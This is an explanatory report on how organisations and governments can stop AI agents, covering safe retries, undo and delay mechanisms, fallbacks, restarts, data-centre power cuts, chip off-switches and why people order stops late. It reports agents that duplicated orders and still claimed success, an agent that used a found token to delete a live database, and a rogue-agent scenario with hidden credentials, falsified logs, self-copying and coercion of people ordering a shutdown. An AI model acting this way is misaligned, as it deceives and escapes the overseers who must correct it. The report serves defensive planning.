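Suppose a company's AI agent sends a supplier an order for 40 cases of milk and shuts down before the supplier replies. When the agent resumes, it has no record of whether the order arrived. If it sends the order again, the company may receive 80 cases, and if it doesn't, the company may receive none.

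Checking the supplier's records before resending a request can prevent duplicates, but it is much less reliable while the original request is still on its way. Li (2026) tested this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by giving nine recent models tasks on six simulated services and making some of their requests fail. When the records could show what had happened, the strongest models almost always checked them and duplicated an action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the same models found no trace of it, sent it again and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Li chose these faults as a test, so the percentages don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary business. But agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something, so the distributor can't rely on them to mention it.

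A better model would not solve this problem, because no agent can tell a lost request from a late one until the late one arrives. An agent that always finishes its task must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend one that is late enough. Waiting reliably prevents this only if somebody knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one.

The solution is to make the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the price to $12" is idempotent, while "cut the price by 10%" is not. An order becomes idempotent if it has a unique key and the supplier ignores any second order with the same key. When every simulated service accepted keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried.

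The distributor's gate, rather than the agents, should therefore assign the keys. In Li's tests, a separate program that attached keys raised the share of tasks completed exactly once to 99%. But the supplier has to cooperate. If it takes orders by email, someone at the distributor will still have to phone to ask about the milk order.

### Undoing an action or delaying it

An order that is safe to repeat can still be unwanted. If the supplier has already accepted it, the company needs a compensating transaction, a second action that offsets the first, such as a cancellation or a refund. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. The paper's software logs every action, pairs each with the action that reverses it, and works backwards through the log because later actions may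 depend on earlier ones. An ordinary program does this, so the recovery doesn't depend on the model's own account of its actions, which may be wrong.

If the software finds no way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having had no effect. This default is risky for a company that wants to clean up after a stop, so the distributor should instead treat any action without a known reversal as permanent.

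Compensation also may not fully reverse an action. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation, which needs its own permissions, can fail and may leave some consequences in place. At the distributor, a closed gate would also block cancellations, so either staff need their own logins with suppliers or the gate must still allow a short list of cancellations. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others. If the ordering agent cancels a delivery of cheese that a dispatch agent has already promised to a customer, someone has to tell the customer.

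Few designers have dealt with this. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of persistent agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

When an action can't be usefully reversed, the best protection is to delay it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's reversible actions go ahead at once but holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole task has succeeded. In a test, the software blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. The method depends on someone labelling each action correctly.

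In spring 2026, the cloud company Railway learned the value of delaying deletions. A customer's AI agent, working on an unrelated problem, found an access token on the customer's computer and used it to delete a live database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that people who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data from its own disaster backups, then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by software. AWS waits longer, 7 to 30 days, before it deletes an encryption key, because data encrypted with that key can't be read once the key is gone.

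A holding period fully protects the company if it is longer than the time needed to notice a fault and stop the agents. Suppose the gate holds every order for 20 minutes before sending it. When the ordering agents go wrong, the alert fires after 6 minutes and the automatic pause takes effect 2 minutes later. By then the agents have placed 160 bad orders, worth $80,000, but all of them are still at the gate, where the engineer can delete them. If staff instead verified the fault before pausing, the agents would keep ordering until minute 43, and the gate would already have sent $230,000 worth of orders.

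The drawback is that every genuine order also waits 20 minutes. The delay hardly matters for stock that arrives the next day, but the rule would work poorly for chilled goods on the loading bay.

### Crash-only software

Most programs have an orderly shutdown procedure and must also survive crashes. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed removing the orderly shutdown, so that the only way to stop a program is to crash it and the only way to start it is to run its recovery procedure.

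"Crash-Only Software" argues that crashing a program should be the only way to stop it. Crashes are unavoidable, so every program needs a good recovery procedure anyway, and a separate shutdown procedure only adds code that can go wrong. Recovery code is usually unreliable because it rarely runs, but a crash-only program runs it at every start. Crashing can also be faster. In an informal comparison, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart after an orderly shutdown and 48 seconds after a crash, with no important data lost.

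The off switch is outside the program and uses none of its code, so it works without an agent's cooperation, as the distributor's gate does. The design also keeps the cost of a stop low and predictable because a sudden stop is the normal way to stop.

Such a program has to keep everything important in a separate store, so that it has nothing to save when someone kills it. It borrows resources for a limited time, as the distributor's agents do with their expiring credentials. Each request carries a time limit and a note of whether it is safe to repeat. Candea and Fox expected these rules to make programs somewhat slower in normal use.

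The design was for websites that handle many short requests, most of them safe to repeat, and it suits some kinds of AI work better than others. The distributor's pricing agents make short, separate decisions, so an engineer could kill them at any moment and lose little work. An agent halfway through a two-hour negotiation with a supplier would be harder to restart cleanly. A training run that saves every 19 minutes would lose about 10 minutes of work to each crash, so a planned pause is better. The design doesn't deal with bad data. If a pricing agent has stored a wrong cost for milk, it will read the same wrong cost after a restart.

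### Keeping essential service going

Even a clean stop leaves customers waiting. A fallback keeps the essential work going during a stop, and it can be simple rules, a weaker model or people. The distributor could use all three.

| Activity | During the first few hours | If the stop lasts for days |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The last approved prices stay up | A manager reviews the best-selling products each morning |
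| Ordering | No new orders | A simple program reorders last month's average quantities |
| Dispatch | Staff release urgent orders | A second model plans deliveries, and staff approve them |

Simple rules are the cheapest option and the least likely to share a fault with the agents. They work well for pricing, where day-old prices are usually good enough, but not for dispatch, because every van's route depends on that day's orders.

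Under a proposal called "safe fallback", AI providers would prepare to shut down a dangerous model and immediately switch its customers to an older model that is weaker but better understood. Regulators would require such plans, much as they require hospitals to have backup power. Anthropic set a small precedent when it decided to pass blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model. It also kept its other models running during the June withdrawal, so a customer who had tested one of them could have switched the same evening.

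The proposal is sensible, but it works only if the fault is in the strong model. If the ordering agents are buying too much because of a bad forecast file, switching to a weaker model won't help, because it will read the same file. A model from the same family may also share the flaw that prompted the stop, and in July OpenAI had to shut down a whole family at once. The older model's servers also need enough spare capacity for everyone who switches to it when the newer one is shut down. The distributor would be safer with a second model from a different provider, but it would have to run some real work on that model every week to check that the distributor's instructions and tools still work with it.

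Companies may need shutdown plans more often if Congress acts. Two further bills on controlling AI followed the AI Kill Switch Act in September 2026. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns organisations to plan for a shutdown of their AI tools.

### How many people the fallback takes

The distributor can't keep enough staff to replace 100 dispatch agents, so it has to decide in advance which orders can't wait. Suppose it picks chilled food and anything going to hospitals and care homes, which together make up a tenth of its orders. It chooses them by how much harm a day's delay would do, not by their price. Other customers see a notice that deliveries are running late.

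On a full day the shop takes 80 orders an hour during the morning shift, 200 in the afternoon and 20 at night. That makes 2,400 orders in all, of which a tenth, or 240, are urgent. An experienced person needs 10 minutes to check an order's payment, find space on a van and book it with the haulier, and works on orders for about 45 minutes of every hour. In the afternoon, the 20 urgent orders an hour take 200 minutes of work, which requires five people.

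| | Urgent orders an hour | Staff needed, in practice | Staff needed, out of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Afternoon | 20 | 5 | 7 |
| Night | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| People to train | | 14 | 20 |

The last row covers a stop that lasts weeks, as the loss of Fable 5 did. The practised team would have to fill 56 shifts a week. At five shifts each, that takes just over 11 people, or 14 if a fifth of them are ill or on leave. Handling every order by hand would take about 119 people.

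The staff also need their own login to the haulier's booking site and a printed copy of the haulier's telephone number. In the new design, only the gate holds the credentials for outside services, so if the gate breaks, staff without these can't reach the haulier either.

The final column assumes that people who rarely do the work take 15 minutes per order instead of 10. If the company trained only 14 people and they had slowed to that pace, the five on the afternoon shift would finish 15 urgent orders an hour while 20 came in. After eight hours, 40 urgent deliveries, including some food, would be waiting.

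### Skill loss

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants. Someone who takes over from an automatic system needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Manual skill fades without use, and operators of a well-automated plant rarely get to use it. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot in both directions. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of her argument, adds that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it.

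The most direct evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from medicine. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study that directly measured such a loss.

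That result is suggestive but weak. Patients were not randomly assigned, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance did not fall significantly, which would be odd if they had lost skill.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also reports that people who asked an AI assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once the researchers took it away. How much independent reasoning people kept up predicted their later skill better than how often they asked for help. But the participants were beginners learning a puzzle over a short period, so the findings may not apply to a dispatcher with ten years' experience.

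The distributor can time its staff instead of settling this debate. If each of the 14 people spends half a day a month dispatching real orders without AI, together they will spend 56 hours and handle about 250 orders, roughly one day's urgent load. The exercise maintains their skill and shows whether an order still takes 10 minutes, but people are slower than the agents. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this trade-off and also considers that a company may pay to train people who then leave.

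A proposal for the chemical industry goes further and would require plants to prove that they can run for 72 hours without AI. Each plant would set conditions for switching the AI off, name the people who may do it, and measure how long staff take to stabilize the process by hand. This is better than a manual that only says people can take over. The 72-hour figure is the weak point, because a plant can often shut down safely in much less time, while a company that lost Fable 5 needed a fallback for more than two weeks. The required time should depend on how long the AI might be unavailable and how long the business can go without the service, which vary from one business to another.

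### Starting again

Restarting too early brings the fault back, and restarting everything at once can cause a new one. The distributor should write the conditions for restarting before a stop, when nobody is pressing for the agents to return.

| Stage | Agents allowed to act | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | None | Staff have fixed the cause, settled every half-finished order and tested the stop again |
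| Small group | 10 | 300 actions in a row without an error |
| Half | 200 | A full afternoon within normal limits |
| All | 400 | |

In the first stage, the agents suggest actions and staff compare them with their own decisions. The 300 actions in the second stage are a rough statistical test. If one action in a hundred were still wrong, there would be only about a 5% chance of completing 300 without an error. The test gives little evidence about faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as a holiday weekend, so the third stage includes a busy afternoon.

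The activities can restart at different times. After the night of wrong prices, the company would restart dispatch first because late deliveries cost the most, but only once staff had removed the underpriced orders. Pricing could restart last, since the shop can sell at the approved prices for another day.

Work piles up during a stop, so a cautious restart prolongs delays. Suppose dispatch is down from noon to 5 p.m. and the shop keeps taking 200 orders an hour. Staff send out the urgent tenth, leaving 900 orders. If all the dispatch agents return at 5 p.m. and can handle 300 orders an hour, they clear the backlog by about 10 p.m. If only half return, they handle 150 an hour, so the backlog keeps growing until orders drop off at 8 p.m., and they finish at about 4 a.m. The extra six hours are reasonable if they allow the company to catch a fault that would otherwise return at full scale,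 but it should tell customers about the delay.

Returning agents can also overload the systems they depend on, as restarting programs did at Google Cloud in June 2025. Candea and Fox describe three protections. A recovering service assigns programs different times to retry. A limit on retries stops programs from trying forever. A program in front of the service holds back new requests until the service has recovered. At the distributor, if each of the 400 agents waits a random time of up to ten minutes before reconnecting, about 40 return each minute.

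The gate should also throw away old requests. A price change that an agent worked out at noon may be wrong by 5 p.m., so each request needs an expiry time. An agent whose request has expired should check the current figures and decide again.

Software can handle some restarts unaided. On the 504-chip training run, Lablup found that automatic restarts eventually succeeded after 4 of 12 failures, a better rate than operators achieved by hand, and typically reduced downtime from 3.3 hours to 1.9. The sample is small, and repeated restarts did not help when the underlying fault remained. An automatic restart makes sense after a chip fails, but it would undo a deliberate stop, so the distributor's agents should stay off until a person orders them back. For the first day after they return, the gate can hold their purchases for an hour instead of 20 minutes, which gives staff more time to catch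 a fault they failed to fix.

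## Stopping the hardware: chips, buildings and power

The distributor's gate, its permit issuers and its cloud accounts all run on software. If an attacker or a faulty agent took over all of them, the engineer's commands would have no effect, and somebody would have to physically disconnect the machines. A physical stop does not depend on any software, but it is the least selective option, because a circuit breaker cuts off everything connected to it. The distributor rents servers in buildings it shares with many other companies, so cutting the power to stop its 400 agents could also take down a hospital's booking system.

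### The last rung of the ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper published in October, looks at how American authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It sets out a ladder of possible responses, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
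|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
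| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Cut the grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates credentials that nobody has listed and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer has no control over the adapted agent or its servers, so the first three rungs fail.

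Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If private firms refused to act, the realistic option would be to go through the courts, and the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". The paper identifies five ways a power cut could fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the system, and uncertainty about laws and institutions. The conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system. In a national catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Congress is considering new shutdown powers, but even a clear legal power would not remove the physical obstacles.

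The system is hard to find partly because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so many small sites could host it. Even the distributor probably couldn't name the buildings its agents run in. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

The six rungs can share a cause of failure, as the safety channels in a chemical plant can. An agent that falsifies its logs can defeat several rungs at once, because people won't revoke credentials or call the data centre if they haven't noticed a problem. A capable system might also deceive or coerce the people who would order the shutdown. The paper therefore treats the failure of every earlier rung as something such a system would try to cause.

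### Why servers outlast the grid

When a utility disconnects a data centre, the servers normally keep running. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains why in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Batteries take over instantly and last long enough to cover a brief disturbance or the time it takes to start a backup generator. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries, with a clutch that connects it to a diesel engine. Once the generators are running, the site can operate until its fuel runs out.

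Suppose the distributor's ordering agents were again wasting $10,000 a minute when the utility cut power to their building. If the backup generators had fuel for 24 hours, the agents could waste another $14.4 million. If the generators didn't work, the servers would stop when the batteries ran out, which took seven minutes in the October failure at Google's London data centre.

The US government has used its emergency powers over electricity to get data centres to run on backup power, not to stop them. In May 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, expected a shortage during a heatwave. On PJM's behalf, Bryson (2026) asked in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* that utilities be able to disconnect data centres, which would then switch automatically to their own generators. The next day, the Department of Energy's *Order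 No. 202-26-23* (2026) authorized PJM to make data centres run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres and similar facilities, and it expired after three days. The department issued a similar authorization in September, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The law behind these orders deals with electricity shortages, and data centres keep computing when they comply.

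Stopping the servers immediately requires cutting the power between them and the backup equipment. Some data centres have an emergency power-off circuit that does this, mainly so that staff or firefighters can make a room safe. One button disconnects the room from the grid, the batteries and the generators, and often turns off the cooling too. It stops healthy machines along with faulty ones, so operators usually put a cover over the button to prevent accidental presses.

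A server that loses power this way also loses whatever was in its memory, including log entries it had not yet written to disk. Those entries may be the only record of which orders were half finished, or of whether an agent had copied itself elsewhere. The distributor can limit the loss by sending each log entry to a separate site as soon as a program creates it.

Cutting the power doesn't revoke an AI agent's credentials. Many operators set their servers to restart automatically when power returns, so the agent's program could start again with the same access.

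### The shock to the grid

On the evening of July 10, 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. A device that protects a transmission line from lightning had failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many data centres count such dips and switch to backup power after three in a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW disconnected at that point. That load stayed off the grid for hours because, under this scheme, staff have to reconnect it by hand.

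NERC found that the data centres' own protective equipment, not any utility, had disconnected them. According to *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), about 60 connection points lost between 2 and 85 MW each. No single site was large enough to cause the event, but many sites reacted to the same signal in the same way.

When so much demand disappears, power stations briefly produce more than is needed, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. A NERC engineer quoted in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* compared the effect to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning. In 2024 the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. Neither rise was large enough to threaten the grid.

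A much larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power after another line failed in northern Virginia. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which led sites drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect from the grid. PJM measured a total fall of 3,779 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its whole grid. The two groups add up to slightly more than that, and the findings are preliminary. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, while the standards allow 30.

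Together, these events show that disconnecting a data centre from the grid does little to stop AI, even though it disrupts the grid. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres, explains that a facility that switches correctly to backup power keeps computing throughout.

The second wave in July also showed that disconnecting one large site can drive its neighbours off the grid, which is a risk in any deliberate cut. A utility can reduce the danger by warning the grid operator and cutting power in steps, for example 1,000 MW in ten steps a minute apart. Reconnection needs the same care. Stopping a site through software can cause a similar shock. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so most of a very large site's demand would vanish if every program ended in the same second.

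Regulators are now working on the problem of data centres disconnecting from the grid by accident. NERC has to submit its first enforceable standards for data centres by December 31, 2026, and PJM expects rules in 2027 on staying connected through brief disturbances. Those rules should prevent some sudden losses of load, but they won't give anyone a way to stop a data centre.

### What Texas requires before connection

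The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025 to protect the grid, requires utilities to be able to cut off large new customers when a shortage forces them to black out part of the grid. The utility must have any necessary equipment installed before it connects the customer. During a long freeze in February 2021, millions of Texas households had lost power while nearby industrial sites kept running, as Utility Dive recounts. The requirement covers customers that connect to the high-voltage transmission network after 2025, except for certain critical industrial and natural gas sites.

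New sites above 75 MW, a threshold that regulators may lower, must also tell the utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half of their demand. In a shortage, the grid operator can have the utility order these sites to run their generators or use less power. A separate, voluntary service pays large customers to cut their demand with at least 24 hours' notice. Regulators published a draft of the detailed connection standards in March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026).

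The timing of the requirement is the part most worth copying, because a company has a strong reason to accept a cutoff switch while it is waiting for a grid connection and little to gain from accepting one afterward. The law also gives utilities a record of where the large sites are and what backup power they have, which would help officials stop one quickly.

The law has large gaps as a way to stop AI, though. It applies only to electricity shortages, and a site can comply by switching to its generators. A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a site could hold thousands of such servers and still fall below the 75 MW threshold. A version meant for AI would need a lower threshold and a switch that also cuts backup power.

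### Chips that need a licence

A stop built into the chips would work even if nobody knew where the chips were. Under a renewable operating licence, a chip works only while its licence is current, and the authority that issues the licence can stop the chip by not renewing the licence. The distributor's five-minute permits use the same principle. The engineer James Petrie first proposed doing this with firmware, the low-level software on a chip, because existing chips have security hardware that could support it. But a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might defeat that hardware at a single point.

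Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes spreading the check over thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, on each new chip. Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
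3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the chip no longer works properly.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the parts of the chip those blocks control, and repeat this on every chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

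The weakest point is probably the authority's signing key, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it on chips already in use. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of a key would be just as serious, because the chips that rely on it would stop for good. Keeping backups in several places reduces that risk, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

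The design leaves open who would decide which chips may run. A government that controlled the keys could use them in a trade dispute to shut down another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the security of an off switch as an open research question, including the risk that a misaligned AI could use the switch to shut down other AI systems. Requiring signatures from several countries would make such abuse harder, but a country whose signature was required might then be able to stop the chips by withholding it.

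False stops are the other big problem. If a chip loses its connection to the authority, it can't renew its licence, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. But a dangerous system could then keep running for days after the authority decided to stop it. That delay may be acceptable for stolen chips in a hidden data centre, which nobody could otherwise stop, but it is far too long for the distributor's ordering agents.

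A power failure would set every allowance to zero. A site with 100,000 chips, each with 1,000 blocks, would then need 100 million licences to resume full work. That many requests at once could overwhelm the licensing service, much as expired leases delayed AWS's recovery in 2025. If licences across a large site ran out together, demand on the grid would also drop suddenly.

An off-switch can't be built into a chip after it leaves the factory. New chips take years to design and manufacture, and older ones remain in use for years more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes off-switches built into hardware as largely theoretical. It rates a much simpler measure, having cloud providers suspend a customer's account, as deployable today. Suspension fails if the customer owns its machines or moves to a provider in a less strict country.

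### Outside data centres

Once an AI system has spread to personal computers, there may be no building to disconnect and no provider to call. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists emergency measures for this case. Investigators could trace copies by their internet addresses, though finding them all may be effectively impossible, according to the paper. Cloud providers, payment services and online job platforms could check their customers' identities so the system can't easily rent servers, move money or hire people. Automatic limits on stock markets and power grids could contain the damage while the search continues.

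The last resorts are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics across a wide area, and deploying cyberweapons. The paper suggests these only as subjects for research and leaves open whether they would work. They look like poor options even as a last resort. Laptops can run on batteries, a copy outside the affected area would survive, and the people hunting for copies need electricity and working telephones. Even inside one company a search can miss a copy, as OpenAI's did in July. Preventing a system from spreading is therefore much more promising than switching off every copy afterwards.

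### From permissions to power

The distributor should normally stop things in the following order.

| Step | What the engineer does | Why it comes here |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Closes the gate | This ends new outside actions quickly, destroys nothing and is easy to reverse |
| Software | Saves the agents' state, then shuts down their programs | Agents can no longer look for a way around the gate, and the programs can finish writing their logs |
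| Machines | Cuts the servers' network connections, copies their disks, then turns them off | This stops programs that ignored the shutdown command and leaves other customers' machines running |
| Power | Asks the cloud provider to cut the supply after the backup equipment | This works when the machines no longer respond, but it affects everything on that supply |

If the engineer cut the power first, a copy on another server could keep using the agents' credentials, and she would have lost evidence she needs to find that copy.

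The order of these steps should not make her wait for one that isn't working. If the gate hasn't confirmed within two minutes that it is closed, she should shut down the programs, and if bad orders are still going out a few minutes later, she should have the servers disconnected. If an attacker controls the gate, she can go straight to disconnecting the servers, and a fire in the server room may justify cutting the power first. Because the distributor rents its servers, it needs the provider's emergency number and an advance agreement on how quickly the provider will isolate them.

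Restarting goes in the opposite order, with permissions restored last. That way, an agent's program that starts by itself when the power returns can't buy anything or change a price.

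## Who may order a stop, and why stops come late

The distributor's gate closes within seconds of an order, but the order may come an hour late. The delay depends on how much evidence the person in charge wants before acting and whether she has the authority to act.

### How sure the engineer has to be

Suppose a fault will do harm worth H unless somebody stops the system. The engineer thinks the fault is real with probability p, and stopping costs C whether it is real or not. If she does nothing, the company loses pH on average. If she stops the system, it loses C. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

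p > C/H

If H is $10 million and C is $1 million, she should stop once she sees more than a 10% chance that the fault is real. If the company cuts the cost of the stop to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

Cheap stops happen earlier because evidence usually builds up gradually. Suppose a certain odd reading indicates a real fault once in a thousand times, and every ten minutes another sign appears that doubles the odds. The probability of a fault passes 0.5% after 30 minutes and 10% after 70. An engineer who would order a $50,000 stop at 0.5% and a $1 million stop at 10% would order the cheaper one 40 minutes earlier.

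Ordering an unreliable stop requires stronger evidence. If the stop works a share q of the time, the threshold rises to C/(qH). The distributor's forty-step stop works at most 67% of the time, so with the $1 million cost she should wait for a 15% chance instead of 10%. A complicated stop therefore takes longer both to order and to carry out.

When the choice is between stopping now and checking first, H is only the harm done during the check. The ordering agents waste $10,000 a minute, and pausing them costs $5,000. If checking and approval take 35 minutes, H is $350,000 and the threshold is about 1.4%, equivalent to the earlier limit of 70 false stops for each real fault. If the check takes five minutes, H is $50,000 and the threshold is 10%. A quick way to check an alert can therefore be worth more than a quick way to stop. Under the formula, a loss of $10 million also counts as ten times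 as bad as a loss of $1 million, so a company that would not survive the larger loss should act on weaker evidence than the formula requires.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to Perez, the company paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments. Development continued, so the pause set OpenAI back far less than abandoning the model would have, and weak evidence was enough to justify it.

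### Why people wait longer than they should

The formula uses the company's costs, but an engineer who orders a stop also risks her own reputation. Suppose she values that damage at $5,000 and expects it even if the stop was right, because nobody will see the harm it prevented. If she waits and the harm happens, she will share the blame with several colleagues, and she values her own loss at $50,000. She will then wait until the chance of harm reaches 10%. Even if the company has spent heavily to cut its own threshold to 0.5%, she will act as though the stop cost $1 million.

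These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a company punishes needless stops more reliably than late ones. The company can lower her threshold by promising not to penalize stops ordered in good faith, and by reviewing late stops as closely as needless ones. Clear authority to order a stop also helps. Legal scholars cited by Perez use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes without really controlling it. Someone in that position has good reason to ask a manager before ordering a stop.

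People also misjudge p. Perez describes research showing that people defer to automated systems even when the systems are wrong, and that their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. After 300 quiet nights, an engineer will tend to read the first bad signal as a glitch.

The fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people on July 6, 1988. Two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared its oil pipeline to shore, and both kept producing after their crews learned of the fire. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, heard that Claymore's operations superintendent repeatedly urged his manager to shut down. The manager held off for about an hour while in touch with the company onshore. Meanwhile, pressure from the other platforms helped push oil back towards Piper and feed the fire.

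Everyone on Claymore knew that Piper was burning, but the manager was unsure whether his own production was making the fire worse, and a shutdown would have been expensive. The inquiry found both managers ill prepared for an emergency on a platform connected to theirs. An earlier stop might not have saved Piper, because a high-pressure gas pipeline burst about twenty minutes after the first explosion and would have held a great deal of gas even after an earlier stop. But the managers didn't know that when they decided to keep producing.

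Stopping the escalator at Davis station would have cost riders nothing, so expense can't explain why they walked past a trapped man. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Indifference explains only part of this, since some riders did try to help. Perez cites a study of security footage that found at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders who pulled at the man may not have thought of the stop button. That would fit the faster response in July, after the transit authority had publicized the button.

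Airline pilots know where their controls are, yet they break off only about 3% of unstable approaches. A go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, but most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so pilots probably conclude from experience that carrying on is fine. According to Perez, aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. The distributor could do the same by making its alert repeat every minute until the engineer stops the agents or records a reason for leaving them on.

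### California's refinery rule

The person who first notices a danger often can't order a stop. US federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a hazardous plant to "qualified operators". Other workers can only refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, a right the Supreme Court upheld in 1980. Refusing protects the worker but doesn't shut down the plant.

California changed this for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Since October 2017, as Perez explains, refinery employers have had to guarantee that any employee may recommend a partial or complete shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and that the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

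The second power matters more because it lets the operator act without waiting for a manager who is asleep or worried about production. The first power gives the operator a reason to listen. Leaving the order to a trained operator also makes sense in a refinery, where an abrupt halt can cause an accident. But the rule can't make the operator agree. Claymore's superintendent made his recommendation several times, but the man with the power to act on it did not follow it.

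A warehouse worker at the distributor who sees pallets of unpaid goods being loaded onto a van may, like the refinery employee, know about the fault before any alert fires. She needs a number to call, an engineer who is required to answer, and a button she can press herself for small, safe stops.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez studied how often anybody stops a harmful system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his method and dropped another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

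Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and decided the hardest cases himself.

In 972 of the incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did:

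| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |

Built-in switches, which are what people usually picture as a kill switch, were the rarest of the five types. The other four depended on a person or institution deciding to act.

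Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found 340 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which he classified as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

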